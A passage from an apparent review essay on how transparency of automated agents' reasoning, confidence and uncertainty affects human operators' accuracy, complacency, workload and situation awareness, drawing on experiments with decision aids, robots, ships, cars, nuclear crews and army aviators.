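In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) put more money at stake on some missions than on others. Participants could check the aid's advice with a calculator, but each check cost them money. When the stakes were high, people checked more often, rejected more of the bad advice and reported higher workload.

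Participants with the more transparent display were no more accurate than those with the less transparent one, but they paid for fewer checks. High stakes slowed decisions only with the less transparent display. Loft and colleagues consider this a benefit because people reached the same accuracy with less effort.

Checking less is reasonable if the display already answered people's question. But the display shows the aid's own working, so it isn't an independent check, as a calculator is. Chen and colleagues use "reliance" for how far an operator depends on the agent instead of consulting other sources, and "compliance" for whether the operator follows its advice. The transparent display increased reliance in that sense. This did no measurable harm here, but it could be dangerous with an agent whose working looks sound when its data are wrong.

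Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, gave 131 students 200 missions each. On each mission, an automated aid recommended one of two vehicles, and participants had 25 seconds to accept its choice or take the other. The aid was right on 75% of missions, and participants learned the right answer afterwards. The vehicles differed in how soon they would arrive, how easily others would notice them and how much fuel they would use, and the importance of each factor changed from mission to mission. Symbols on a map showed conditions, such as rain, that would affect a vehicle on its route.

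For half the missions, the display showed only how much weight the aid gave each factor. For the other half, it also showed which vehicle the aid rated better on each factor, and bar graphs of how it had adjusted the scores for rain and other conditions. This made the aid's errors visible. If it had failed to account for rain, the rain symbol was missing above the bar, and if it had miscalculated the effect, the number was wrong. The researchers also included a few harmless errors in good recommendations, so that rejecting every plan with a mistake would sometimes be wrong.

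The results for the 64 students who saw no further information were:

| Measure | Less transparent | More transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Bad advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.79 | 2.18 |
| Bias (c) | −0.23 | −0.40 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.9 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload (1–10) | 4.56 | 4.31 |
| Trust (1–5) | 2.29 | 2.58 |

With the more transparent display, everything improved except the rejection of bad advice. In 100 missions, a typical participant wrongly rejected about 11 good recommendations with the less transparent display and 7 with the more transparent one, but accepted about 7 bad ones with either. The more transparent display helped participants tell good plans from bad, but it also made them more willing to accept recommendations, and for bad advice the two effects canceled out.

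Tatasciore and colleagues warn designers about this shift toward agreement, but whether it is harmful depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If both kinds are equally bad, people should lean toward accepting advice from an aid that is right three times in four, and in signal detection theory the best value of c is ln(25/75) ÷ d′. Using the group averages, that is about −0.61 with the less transparent display and −0.50 with the more transparent one. The participants were too skeptical with both, and the more transparent display brought them closer to the best value. But if accepting a bad plan is three times as bad as rejecting a good one, the best value of c is 0, and the same shift takes people further from it.

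Before using the aid, the 64 students in the table completed 20 practice missions on their own. They were right 84% of the time and took 14 seconds per mission. With the aid, the hit and rejection rates imply about 82% accuracy for the less transparent display and 87% for the more transparent one. The comparison is rough because practice always came first, but it suggests that when people could not see how the aid reached its advice, which was right 75% of the time, it saved them a couple of seconds without making them more accurate.

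Other experiments with this kind of task found a similar pattern. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) found that people accepted 94% of good advice with a highly transparent display and 88% with a moderately transparent one. The extra information mainly kept people from rejecting good advice when the aid was less reliable. Transparency had no overall effect on how often they rejected bad advice. Gegoff and colleagues suspected that people working with a reliable aid did not check the details closely enough to notice its mistakes.

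In another of these experiments, published by Bhaskara, Loft and others in 2021, a more transparent display made people worse at telling good advice from bad and more likely to accept bad advice. Tatasciore and colleagues mention that result alongside the more favorable ones. The effect of transparency can therefore differ even when the tasks are similar.

### Telling people how confident the adviser is

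An agent could state how sure it is. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this with the other 67 students, who saw every recommendation labeled "highly confident" or "somewhat confident." In each set of 100 missions, the aid was right on 45 of the 50 "highly confident" recommendations and 30 of the 50 "somewhat confident" ones, and the students had learned these rates in training.

The students with labels did no better overall than those without, on accuracy, speed, workload or trust. They did pay attention to the labels, as their decisions show:

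| Label | Good advice accepted | Bad advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Somewhat confident | 87% | 74% |
| Highly confident | 91% | 64% |

When the aid labeled its advice "highly confident," people accepted more of its recommendations, including the rare bad ones. When the label was "somewhat confident," they rejected more recommendations, both good and bad, and took longer. The labels changed how readily people accepted advice but did not improve their ability to tell good advice from bad.

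One reason is that "somewhat confident" advice was still right 60% of the time, so someone who knew only the label should have accepted it. The label could help only by showing people when to check the other information more carefully. The researchers had hoped that low confidence would lead people to consult the more transparent display. They found no sign of this, as the labels had the same effect on accuracy with both displays.

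An aid's confidence can be useful when it is more extreme. In a 2006 experiment on aircraft icing, John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter gave pilots an aid that was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and only 25% of the time when it was low. Pilots who saw the confidence followed bad advice less often. Some reported always rejecting low-confidence advice, which would be right three times in four. By contrast, Megan Bartlett and Jason McCarley found no benefit when an aid that judged whether a pattern of dots was mostly blue or mostly orange showed its certainty as a rating, a percentage or odds such as 39:1.

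Tatasciore and colleagues distinguish confidence in a recommendation from uncertainty about something in the surroundings. An operator who reads "somewhat confident" learns that plan A may be wrong, while one who reads "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed" learns what to check. This difference may explain why uncertainty information helped Mercado and colleagues' participants reject bad advice while confidence labels did little, though the two experiments also differed in other ways. If this explanation is right, the line about search time on the plan A screen would be more useful than the figure of 70–85%.

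*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) describes an experiment with uncrewed vehicles in which some participants received reminders to take their time and check the display carefully whenever their trust was out of line with the aid's reliability. The more transparent display improved accuracy, speed, workload, trust and usability, but the reminders did not make people more accurate or increase the benefit of transparency. Like a confidence label, these general warnings encouraged care without showing where the mistake might be.

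### Forecasts, maintenance and displays that did not help

Short (2026), in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, asked students whether a school should close because of snow. The rule was to close it if at least 6 inches fell. The forecast led to the right decision 70% of the time for some students and 90% of the time for others. Each student made ten decisions with the forecast alone and ten with the forecast plus its raw data, shown as icons for temperature, humidity and air pressure, and a map of the storm, the wind and the school.

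In the first experiment, with 208 students, the raw data always agreed with the forecast, even when the forecast was wrong, so the data could not help anyone spot a bad forecast. Short designed it this way to represent errors caused by unpredictable weather instead of a faulty program. Students trusted individual forecasts more when they came with data, but made fewer correct decisions. Most students (78%) still preferred the forecasts with data, and 55% thought those forecasts were more accurate, although both kinds were equally reliable.

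The fall in accuracy may be partly an artifact of the experiment's design, because the blocks with and without data used different forecasts. At 90% reliability, the single wrong forecast was for 6 inches in the block without data and for 4 inches in the block with data. Six inches is the threshold for closing, where people were most inclined to overrule the forecast, so people without the data were more likely to be right by luck. The experiment is good evidence that data people cannot check do not help, but weaker evidence that such data do harm.

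In the second experiment, with 163 students, the raw data now matched the snow that actually fell, so a student who read them correctly could see when the forecast was wrong. With the data, students followed the forecast less often, mainly when it was only 70% reliable. But their accuracy did not change significantly, which means they overruled correct forecasts as well as wrong ones.

Short thinks the students did not read the icons as intended, and nobody had told them how the icons translated into inches. The icons were also imprecise where precision mattered most. Two signs of heavy snow meant 4 to 6 inches and three meant 6 to 8, but every misleading forecast was within 2 inches of the threshold. Differences between the blocks' test forecasts may also have hidden a small benefit.

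In *Automation Transparency in a Machine Learning (ML)-based Decision Support System*, Rajabiyazdi describes an experiment in which 24 people used a machine-learning system that advised them on condition-based maintenance, which means servicing a machine when data suggest it needs attention instead of at fixed intervals. The experiment found no evidence that showing the reasons behind the system's output improved people's reliance on it or their performance.

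The result suggests that reasons don't always help, but the experiment was small. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* reports that the usual effect of the Loft group's transparent display on accuracy is 0.43 standard deviations, and that the group needed 73 participants for a 95% chance of detecting it. The maintenance experiment had 24 participants, who each used both displays, so its chance of detecting an effect that size would be only about 50%. It therefore cannot rule out a benefit as large as those in the vehicle experiments.

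### What people were able to check

Transparency helped most clearly when people had something to compare with the agent's reasoning. Participants in Mercado and colleagues' study had messages about the commander's wishes and events on the ground, and the display showed which assumptions those messages might prove wrong. In the 2024 vehicle experiment, the map listed the conditions and the graphs showed which of them the aid had taken into account. Students in the first weather experiment could not make this kind of comparison, because the data contained the same mistake as the forecast.

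People also need to know how to make the comparison. The vehicle students had a 20-minute lesson and did 20 missions by hand before they saw any advice, then did 100 missions with each display. The weather students had two practice trials and made ten decisions with each kind of forecast. This difference in practice could explain why visible errors did not help in the second weather experiment. It also suggests that transparency works best for people who could do the job without the agent, which is worrying if automation erodes that skill over time.

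People in the 2024 experiment could check the aid's advice, but the fuller display did not lead them to reject more bad advice. One likely reason is that the display made it easy to confirm a good plan but hard to notice an omission. A green border marked the vehicle that the aid judged better on each factor. To notice that the aid had overlooked the rain, a student had 25 seconds to find the rain on the map and see that a symbol was missing from the graph.

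An agent cannot flag a factor that it has overlooked. The designer therefore has to show the conditions taken directly from the map beside the list the agent used, so that the person can easily see any difference. The plan A screen, for example, could show a line from the guards' log, such as "Road reports in the last hour: service road reopened", next to the planner's statement that the road is closed. The National Academies committee's advice to show raw data supports this design.

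Motivation also matters. Loft and colleagues found that people caught more bad advice when more money was at stake, and complacency could weaken the effect of even a clear display.

These explanations come from comparing experiments that differed in their tasks, participants and error rates. Only Short changed whether errors were visible while keeping the rest of the task the same, using two separate groups. A stronger test would give the same people one display and make half of the agent's errors visible on it. If checking is what matters, people should reject more of the visibly bad advice but no more of the other advice.

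Most participants in these experiments were students doing one task with a clear right answer, and in the 2024 and weather experiments they learned the answer after every decision. That feedback teaches people how much to rely on an agent, but many operators never get it. Tatasciore and colleagues note that studies with experts in more realistic settings have generally found benefits too, but that experts often supervise automation that acts without waiting for their approval.

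## Transparency when a person monitors an agent that acts on its own

The planner at the base needs the operator's approval to launch a vehicle, but not to change its route in flight. Once Hawk is in the air, the planner may steer it around a fog bank, give its search area to Heron or call it home while the operator is on the radio with the guards. The screen can show the same goals, reasons and forecasts as it did for plan A, but the operator has nothing to approve and so has no particular moment to read them.

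When an agent only recommends actions, the operator has to look at each recommendation because the work waits for an answer. An agent that acts on its own continues whether or not anyone is watching, so an operator who says nothing has in effect agreed. The operator has to notice any action that should not have happened while also attending to other tasks.

Such actions are also rare. The decision aids in the vehicle experiments were wrong at least a quarter of the time, and nobody would let an agent with that record fly drones unattended. If the planner makes one mistake in 200 route changes and each check takes ten seconds, the operator spends 33 minutes checking for every mistake found. A clearer display that cut each check to four seconds would reduce this to 13 minutes, but the operator would still spend nearly all of that time confirming correct route changes.

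### Complacency in the RoboLeader experiments

RoboLeader is software that plans routes for a small team of robots, so that one soldier can direct the software instead of steering each robot. In earlier tests, giving RoboLeader more autonomy did not always improve people's performance and sometimes made it worse. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) suspected complacency was the cause, and measured it by counting how often people accepted a wrong route change. They ran two experiments, with 60 people in each, to test whether showing RoboLeader's reasons would reduce complacency.

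People still had to accept or reject each route change, so these experiments fall between judging advice and monitoring. They are relevant here because participants also had many other tasks. Each person guided a convoy of three vehicles through three half-hour missions, watched camera feeds for hostile figures, read messages from headquarters (some meant for other units) and answered 18 questions per mission. A message arrived about every 30 seconds. Even so, five people across the two experiments fell asleep, and the researchers dismissed them.

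In each mission, RoboLeader recommended leaving the planned route six times because of a possible hazard, and two of those recommendations were wrong. Messages from headquarters contained all the information needed to spot the wrong ones, such as a note that the area was now clear. Twenty people saw only the recommendation, 20 also saw the reason (such as a possible roadside bomb), and 20 saw the recommendation, the reason, and how many hours old the report was.

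The map showed hazards only on the current route in one experiment, and on both the current route and the alternative in the other. In the second case, RoboLeader's reasons also listed every hazard and how much weight it carried. The percentages, d′ and c below are approximate because they are calculated from the group averages.

| Hazards on the map | RoboLeader's message | Bad changes accepted | Good changes rejected | d′ | c | Trust (12–84) |
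|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current route only | Recommendation | 54% | 7% | 1.4 | −0.8 | 59 |
| Current route only | With reason | 19% | 9% | 2.2 | −0.2 | 54 |
| Current route only | With reason and age of report | 44% | 6% | 1.7 | −0.7 | 62 |
| Both routes | Recommendation | 17% | 31% | 1.5 | +0.2 | 51 |
| Both routes | With reasons | 15% | 32% | 1.5 | +0.3 | 52 |
| Both routes | With reasons and age of report | 25% | 26% | 1.3 | 0.0 | 52 |

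When the map showed only the current route, giving reasons for recommended changes cut the acceptance of bad changes by about two-thirds. Without reasons, six of the 20 participants accepted all six bad changes, although headquarters had given them enough information to reject every one. The reasons probably helped people recall the relevant message. "Potential IED", for example, could remind them of what headquarters had said about bombs, while a recommendation alone gave no such cue. The reasons did not slow people down.

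Adding the age of the report undid most of this gain. Wright and colleagues had hoped it would encourage people to weigh the quality of the information, but the hour-old fog report in this experiment confused people, and they tended to defer to the software. Trust ratings did not reveal the problem, since people reported the least trust in the version they used best and the most in the version with the age of the report.

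When the map showed hazards on both routes, giving the agent's reasons made no significant difference. People accepted few bad route changes even without the reasons, so there was little complacency to reduce. Wright and colleagues conclude that knowing more about the surroundings can offset some of the harm from unhelpful explanations.

However, the d′ and c columns suggest that people who saw hazards on both routes were no better at telling good changes from bad than those who saw one route and no reasons. They were just more reluctant to accept any change, and rejected about three in ten of the good ones. They made about 13 correct decisions out of 18, while accepting every change would have given them 12. Participants had mostly replaced misuse with disuse, which a researcher who counted only the bad changes accepted would mistake for a cure for complacency.

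Individual differences also mattered more with the busier map. Participants with smaller working memories accepted more bad changes, and those who scored high on a questionnaire about willingness to rely on automation chose worse routes overall. Scores on the questionnaire did not predict performance when the map showed only one route. Designers who test a crowded display on a few capable volunteers may therefore not notice that it overwhelms other people.

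### Watching a robot soldier

Experiments on the Autonomous Squad Member, the robotic mule that carries supplies for infantry, come closer to pure monitoring. Participants watched the robot travel and answered questions about it, but did not direct it or approve its choices.

Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, divided 45 students into three groups of 15. One group saw colored icons for the state of the robot's battery, mechanics, communications and sensors. Another also saw colored zones on the map, where shelling, radio jamming or rough ground might harm the robot, or where conditions would help it. The last group saw the zones, a forecast of the robot's resources at the end of the trip, and shading that marked uncertain information. The researchers asked each question 18 times. The average shares of correct answers for six of the eight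 questions were:

| Question | Status only | Status and zones | Status, zones, forecast and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which resources are currently green? | 92% | 86% | 87% |
| Which resources were last reduced? | 79% | 87% | 76% |
| When did the robot's status last change? | 60% | 63% | 64% |
| How many hazard zones are visible? | 61% | 88% | 89% |
| What type of hazard did the robot last go through? | 37% | 79% | 81% |
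| Why were the resources reduced? | 31% | 86% | 79% |

The last three rows favor transparency, but the group with only status icons could not see any zones, so Boyce and colleagues judged the comparison unfair and left those questions out. On four questions that everyone could answer from the screen, the three groups averaged 78%, 78% and 76%. The extra information helped people answer questions about what it showed but did not make them more aware of anything else. Adding forecasts and uncertainty to status and zones brought no measurable improvement. Trust rose slightly over the session only in the group that saw zones without forecasts.

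The project's next displays did better. In *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen, 2017), 60 people monitored the robot while also watching for threats in a virtual environment, so they had to divide their attention. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, each participant used four versions of the display. The most basic version showed the robot's status and goals, and the others successively added the main motive behind its current action, predicted outcomes, and uncertainty.

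People understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its next action better when the screen showed predicted outcomes than when it showed the motive alone. Their trust was also highest with predicted outcomes. Workload did not differ between displays. Adding uncertainty information did not improve awareness further, and trust fell slightly but not significantly.

These results give designers limited guidance, partly because the gains were modest. The choice of display accounted for roughly 6% of the variation in comprehension scores, as Skraaning and colleagues note in judging the evidence for the SAT model unconvincing. They also cite an experiment by Guznov and colleagues in which people supervised a robot following a path, and the amount of information the robot provided had no effect on SA. Another limitation is that the questions were about the robot. Knowing why the mule turned left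 is useful to a soldier only if it helps with the soldier's own job, and the awareness scores do not measure whether it does.

Both experiments asked people to watch the robot, but neither focused on its mistakes. The US Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019) describes the results of the project's final study, which focused on mistakes. Participants watched several teams of soldiers and a robot cross a simulated training course and judged each robot. The soldiers always reacted correctly, but the robot sometimes misread the situation and did the wrong thing. It always gave reasons for its actions and their expected outcomes, and in some trials it also gave the underlying logic.

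The deeper explanation mattered much less than whether people had seen the robot fail. After an error, participants rated the robot as less reliable, even when it made no further mistakes. Their ratings rose slowly as it kept working properly, but they remained less confident in their own judgment of the robot than participants who had seen no errors. They also trusted it less and rated it less likable, intelligent and safe. More transparency raised trust only in how the robot gathered and filtered information.

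Trust should fall after a robot misreads a situation, because that robot is more likely to make such a mistake again than one with a clean record. The loss of trust is therefore not a failure of transparency. An explanation could help observers judge how far trust should fall. For example, observers who learn that the robot took cover because it mistook a friendly patrol for an enemy might doubt it only near patrols. The study did not find that the extra explanation produced this selective doubt.

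### Professional navigators reading a ship's plans

Most of these participants were students watching a game-like simulation. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, recruited 34 nautical navigators and showed them the output of a system that steers a ship clear of other vessels and shallow water. The navigators worked through 16 traffic situations, which were either simple or complex. Four versions of the display showed different amounts of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

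Greater transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without adding to their workload. Complex traffic lowered their situation awareness, raised their workload and slowed their reading. But transparency canceled out the effect of complexity on comprehension, so navigators understood the system's reasoning about as well in crowded waters, where they most need help, as in quiet ones.

However, navigators took longer to work out what the system had decided and planned when the display also showed its reasoning. Van de Merwe and colleagues warn developers to be careful when applying transparency to urgent situations. A navigator ten miles from the nearest ship can spare the extra seconds, while one about to meet a ferry in a narrow channel may need to see only the planned turn.

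The researchers also asked the navigators to interpret the display, which guaranteed that they would look at it. The officers of the Royal Majesty could have explained the letters on their GPS screen too, if asked. This kind of experiment shows that people can understand a display, but not whether an officer would read it on a quiet night.

### Awareness of the agent and awareness of everything else

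While operators read an agent's display, they are not watching the sea, the road or the fence. Endsley's distinction between agent SA and taskwork SA suggests that transparency could raise one at the expense of the other, but few experiments have measured both.

In the RoboLeader experiments, when the map showed only the current route, the group that saw reasons and report ages did best on headquarters' questions about people and objects around the convoy. This group also readily accepted bad route changes. Wright and colleagues suspect a trade-off between tasks, in which people who deferred to the software had more attention left for the cameras. However, all three groups spotted about the same number of hostile figures, around 45.

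Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026), in *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?*, compared the two kinds of awareness. Thirty people took part in a mock search and rescue with a robot dog in a maze of tables, chairs and boxes. The robot went ahead to find places where someone needed help, and participants walked to each one and solved a word puzzle there. A researcher steered the robot so that it behaved the same way for everyone.

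Half the participants followed the robot on a phone map that showed its position, its planned path and the next destination. The other half wore augmented-reality glasses that drew the same information onto the room. Red arrows on the floor marked the robot's path, and a red ball floated above the robot and stayed visible through obstacles. The glasses also showed a small map in one corner.

The researchers froze the task three times and asked participants six questions each time, three about the robot and three about the room. One freeze came just after a remote-controlled car sped out from behind a table. Participants had to say which way the car was heading, whether it was moving toward their path, and whether it would cross ahead of them or behind. They also had to say where the robot was, whether it was getting closer, and whether it might collide with them if they stood still.

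The glasses helped people perceive the robot. At the freeze with the car, 13 of the 15 people with glasses knew where the robot was, compared with 7 of the 15 with phones. The glasses did not help people understand what the robot was doing or predict where it would go next, and they made no difference to awareness of the room at any level.

Eye tracking suggests a reason. People wearing the glasses spent much less time looking at the small map than phone users spent looking at the phone. They felt that the interface drew them away from their surroundings less, and they were somewhat more confident of noticing unexpected events. But much of the attention this freed went to the arrows, the ball and the other graphics rather than to the car or the person walking past. Qu and colleagues conclude that reducing the time people spend looking at a screen does not direct their attention to their surroundings.

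With 15 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on awareness of the room, in either direction. It also compared two ways of presenting information and had no group that received less information. Still, the mismatch between how aware people felt and how they scored should worry designers, because people who believe they are watching the room have little reason to look harder. The same risk applies to the animated route lines on the plan A screen, which would help the operator follow Hawk but might also keep the operator from looking at the rest of the base.

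### Cars that show when they are unsure

Driving experiments test the handover that monitoring is supposed to protect, when the automation reaches its limits and a person who has been doing something else has to take over. They have also found some of the clearest benefits of transparency, using displays that show very little information.

Johannes Beller, Matthias Heesen and Mark Vollrath published a simulator experiment in 2013 in which a highly automated car drove while people worked on other tasks. Some drivers saw a symbol when the automation was uncertain. When the automation failed, these drivers kept a larger safety margin, measured as the time left before a collision, than drivers without the symbol. They also had better situation awareness, understood better that the system could fail, and trusted it more.

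Tove Helldin and colleagues found the opposite effect on trust in the same year. Some of their 59 drivers saw a display of how well the car could drive itself in the current conditions. These drivers trusted the car less than the others did and spent more time looking away from the road, but they took control faster when they had to. Both groups of researchers treated their result as a success, and both may be right, because whether trust should rise or fall depends on how much people trusted the car to begin with and how well it drove.

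In a 2019 experiment by Alexander Kunze and colleagues, a display showed the car's uncertainty as a stylized heartbeat with a number beside it. Drivers looked at the road more often when uncertainty rose and less often when it fell, and they took over control more safely. They also reported higher workload and did worse on a simultaneous visual search task, because they had to watch the heartbeat as well.

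Uncertainty displays helped people watching the Squad Member less than they helped drivers, and confidence labels did little for students judging advice. The groups probably needed to know different things. Students judging a recommendation were already looking at it, so the label "somewhat confident" served only as a caution. A driver absorbed in another task needs to know when to look up, and a single rising signal can provide that, so an uncertainty display in a car works mainly as an early, gradual alarm.

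Such an alarm depends on the car detecting its own difficulty. A car that mistakes a white truck for bright sky may register no uncertainty, and a driver who has learned to rely on a calm heartbeat display will be looking elsewhere. The Royal Majesty's silent position alarm had the same weakness. Simulator studies in which uncertainty reliably rises before a failure do not test how people fare when it does not. They also provide little evidence on whether the information or the way control is handed over matters more, which is why the U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory varied the two separately in a study of 24 aviators.

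### Nuclear crews and an agent that runs the plant

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, ran three experiments with licensed operating crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator, which reproduces an entire control room. Such conditions are rare in this field, where studies more often test a few dozen students at desktop computers.

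Two of the experiments dealt with automation of individual components. A nuclear plant has thousands of small automatic functions, such as controllers that hold the water in a tank at a set level and interlocks that stop a pump from starting while a valve is closed. Operators can be surprised when one of these functions acts without their knowledge. In both experiments, crews performed better when the displays made the functions visible, as the principle of transparency predicts.

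The third experiment tested a different kind of automation, an agent that took control of the plant and carried out the steps of operating procedures. Dedicated displays showed the crews what the agent was doing, but the benefits did not reappear. Skraaning and Jamieson advise developers not to assume that a principle that works for components also works for agents.

The result matters because an agent that runs a procedure is much more like the planner at the base, and many newer systems, than a tank controller is. But at least three things changed between the component experiments and the agent experiment, and any of them could explain the result.

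Information about a tank controller can appear beside the tank on the plant display, so an operator who checks the water level sees the controller's state in the same glance. A dedicated agent display requires a separate look, which people tend to skip when they are busy. If separate displays were the whole explanation, moving the agent's information onto the plant displays would restore the benefits of transparency.

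Other experiments only partly support this explanation. The Squad Member's display and the ship navigators' display also showed information about the agent, and people learned from both. When Qu and colleagues moved a robot's information from a phone into the scene, only the simplest kind of awareness improved. Placement probably matters, but good placement has not been enough to produce understanding.

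The scale of the automation affects what a display needs to show. A tank controller has one goal and a few states, so a small symbol can describe it fully. Procedure automation coordinates many components over time, and operators need to know how a current step will affect the plant several steps later. A display may show every step and still leave operators to work out those effects themselves.

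Monitoring gets harder as the number of agents grows. In *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), 12 students worked with agents that assigned uncrewed vehicles or held a ship on course. The total amount of work was always the same, but watching two agents at once rather than one at a time raised workload from 40 to 48 on the NASA scale and lowered self-rated SA. The navigators' results seem to conflict with this, since transparency helped them most when traffic was complex. But that complexity was in the sea around the ship, and the system's own plan may still have been simple enough to draw as a line on a chart.

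Plant crews working with automated components still decide what to do next, and they use information about a controller's state to make that decision. When an agent carries out the procedure, the crew mostly watches. The same information no longer affects any choice the crew makes, so people have less reason to seek it out or remember it. This fits the meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, in which the drawbacks of automation grew most sharply once the machine chose the action.

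By contrast, a second experiment by Xu and colleagues found that transparency helped people stay in the loop. Twenty-two students used the two agents with either a plain display or one that also showed the agents' reasoning. They used a scale devised by Jamieson and Skraaning to rate how hard it was to follow what a program was doing and to tell whether it was causing a deviation. Average difficulty scores fell from 13.8 with the plain display to 11.8 with the fuller one. Workload also fell, and accuracy rose from about 75% to 82%.

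Xu and colleagues' students had to choose a vehicle or classify the ship's condition, on a scale from "OK" to "Full takeover," on every trial rather than just watch. Every piece of information therefore had an immediate use, as it does for a crew working with automated components. The fuller ship display also analyzed the readings for them, so part of the gain in accuracy may have come from this help rather than from a clearer view of the agent. The SA and out-of-the-loop scores were also the students' own ratings.

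The changed role fits the wider evidence best. The reasons RoboLeader gave helped people who had a decision to make, and uncertainty displays helped drivers who were about to take over. People who only observed the Squad Member learned more about the robot, but it is unknown whether they would have handled its mistakes any better. This support is indirect, though, and a null result from experienced crews could also be due to small samples, since licensed operators are scarce and a small experiment can miss a moderate benefit.

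One experiment could separate the explanations. It would keep the procedure automation and independently vary where the agent's information appears (on its own display or beside the plant equipment it controls) and whether the agent runs straight through or stops at a few important steps for the crew to confirm the next one. Running all four combinations on both a short and a long procedure would also test scale. If the benefit returned only when the agent stopped for confirmation, designers would have to accept that transparency cannot fully make up for taking decisions away from the crew, and they would have to give the crew back some of the time that automation saves.

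## Workload, timing and how much to show

Each extra line on a display adds to the operator's workload, but it can also save work. When the planner reports "Service road closed", the operator at the base has to find the line, read it and decide whether it matters. Without that line, the operator might have to search the guards' log to find out why the planner passed over Bison.

Suppose the line takes two seconds to read, searching the log takes 30 seconds, and the planner makes 60 recommendations in a watch. The operator then spends two minutes per watch reading the line, and recovers that time if it replaces at least four searches of the log. An operator who would never have searched the log saves no time, although the line may still prevent a mistake.

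This may be why experiments have found conflicting effects on workload. The fuller display reduced workload for the students in the 2024 vehicle experiment, who had to judge every recommendation anyway. The heartbeat display increased it for the drivers in Kunze and colleagues' experiment, who had other work to do. Timing also matters, because two seconds that are trivial on a quiet night are harder to spare when six alerts arrive in five minutes.

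### Army aviators and a workload panel

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, studied the burden of extra information on people used to busy displays. They tested 24 qualified US Army aviators, who had an average of about 2,600 flight hours. The pilots did four tasks at once on a desktop simulator: pressing a button whenever a light came on, following radio instructions addressed to their own call sign, holding a drifting circle on a target with a joystick, and keeping two fuel tanks near a set level.

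An automatic system could take over any of the four jobs, and did each about as well as a good beginner. It decided when to step in by estimating the pilot's workload with a computer model, which gave a score to each of 192 combinations of tasks. A future version might use heart rate or pupil size instead. The system moved to take a job from the pilot when the score rose above an upper limit, and to give one back when it fell below a lower limit.

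With voluntary handoffs, a switch changed color to suggest the move, and the pilot decided. With forced handoffs, the system made the move and the pilot could not refuse. The researchers combined each method with two displays. The opaque display had only the four switches. The transparent one added a panel with the two limits, a graph of estimated workload over the past ten seconds and the next five, and some controls for adjusting how the system made its choices. Each pilot worked for ten minutes with each of the four combinations.

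The researchers froze the task to ask SAGAT questions, scored from 0 to 1. They also tracked the pilots' eyes and collected workload ratings on the NASA-TLX questionnaire. Some of the averages were:

| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
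| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Score on the lights task | 64 | 67 | 68 | 67 |
| NASA-TLX workload | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |
| Looking time on the fuel task while automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

In Vogl and colleagues' study, the averages support only one of the paper's conclusions about the transparent panel, that it lowered comprehension. The paper also concludes that the panel raised workload, made multitasking less efficient and lowered projection. But projection scores were about twice as high with the panel, multitasking was more efficient, and the pilots' workload ratings hardly differed.

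The conflict may come from a sign error. The researchers reversed the efficiency and task scores so that a higher number would always mean more workload, but in the discussion they seem to interpret the reversed scores as if higher still meant better. They may have made a similar mistake with projection. The opaque displays scored higher on the statistical function that best separated the two displays, but that function gives projection a negative weight, so a higher score goes with worse projection. If the averages are right, the panel helped pilots look ahead and handle multiple tasks but somewhat reduced their understanding of what was going on. Until the researchers resolve the discrepancy, the experiment is weak evidence that transparency overloads people.

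The panel lowered comprehension scores by 0.13 when handoffs were forced and by only 0.03 when they were voluntary. The handoff method made a larger difference than the panel, since pilots who approved each change understood the situation much better with either display. Some of that advantage came from the test itself, because one question was about which jobs the system had recently run, and that is easier to remember for someone who agreed to each handoff.

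Trust varied with the handoff method, but the panel had no significant effect on it. The clearest sign was in the pilots' eye movements, which showed that they kept watching the fuel task when the system had taken it by force, especially with the panel on. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as distrust, but a pilot who may get a task back without warning has good reason to monitor it even when the system is performing well. Ratings of the system's performance differed little between the four combinations of handoff method and panel setting.

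The experiment also tested an unusual kind of transparency, because the panel mostly showed the pilots an estimate of their own workload and little about how well the automation was doing its jobs. The panel included controls as well as information, so the results cannot separate the effects of the two. The tasks were simple compared with flying, and ten minutes is a short time to learn to use a new panel.

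Vogl and colleagues recommend opaque displays and voluntary handoffs as the default in demanding flight. They would reserve transparency for training, quiet phases, or when the pilot asks for it. The case for voluntary handoffs is fairly strong, but the recommendation to hide information depends on the disputed results. The experiment also did not include a display that pilots could call up on demand.

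### Before, during or after the task

The advice to save transparency for quieter moments is part of a wider dispute, which the National Academies committee lists as an open research question. On one side, Endsley and the US Air Force argue that real-time transparency matters more for systems that learn, because developers may update them every month, week or day. Endsley's *Supporting Human-AI Teaming* argues that the best support for situation awareness is a display of what the system is doing now and will do next.

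Christopher Miller, who has long studied how people delegate work to automation, thinks that explaining an agent's reasons during operation requires attention that operators do not have. Organizations often automate because people are overloaded, and operators who attend to the agent's reasons have less attention for everything else. Sometimes the information cannot reach them at all, for instance when an enemy jams the radio link. Miller proposes moving much of the explanation to planning and training beforehand and to debriefing afterwards.

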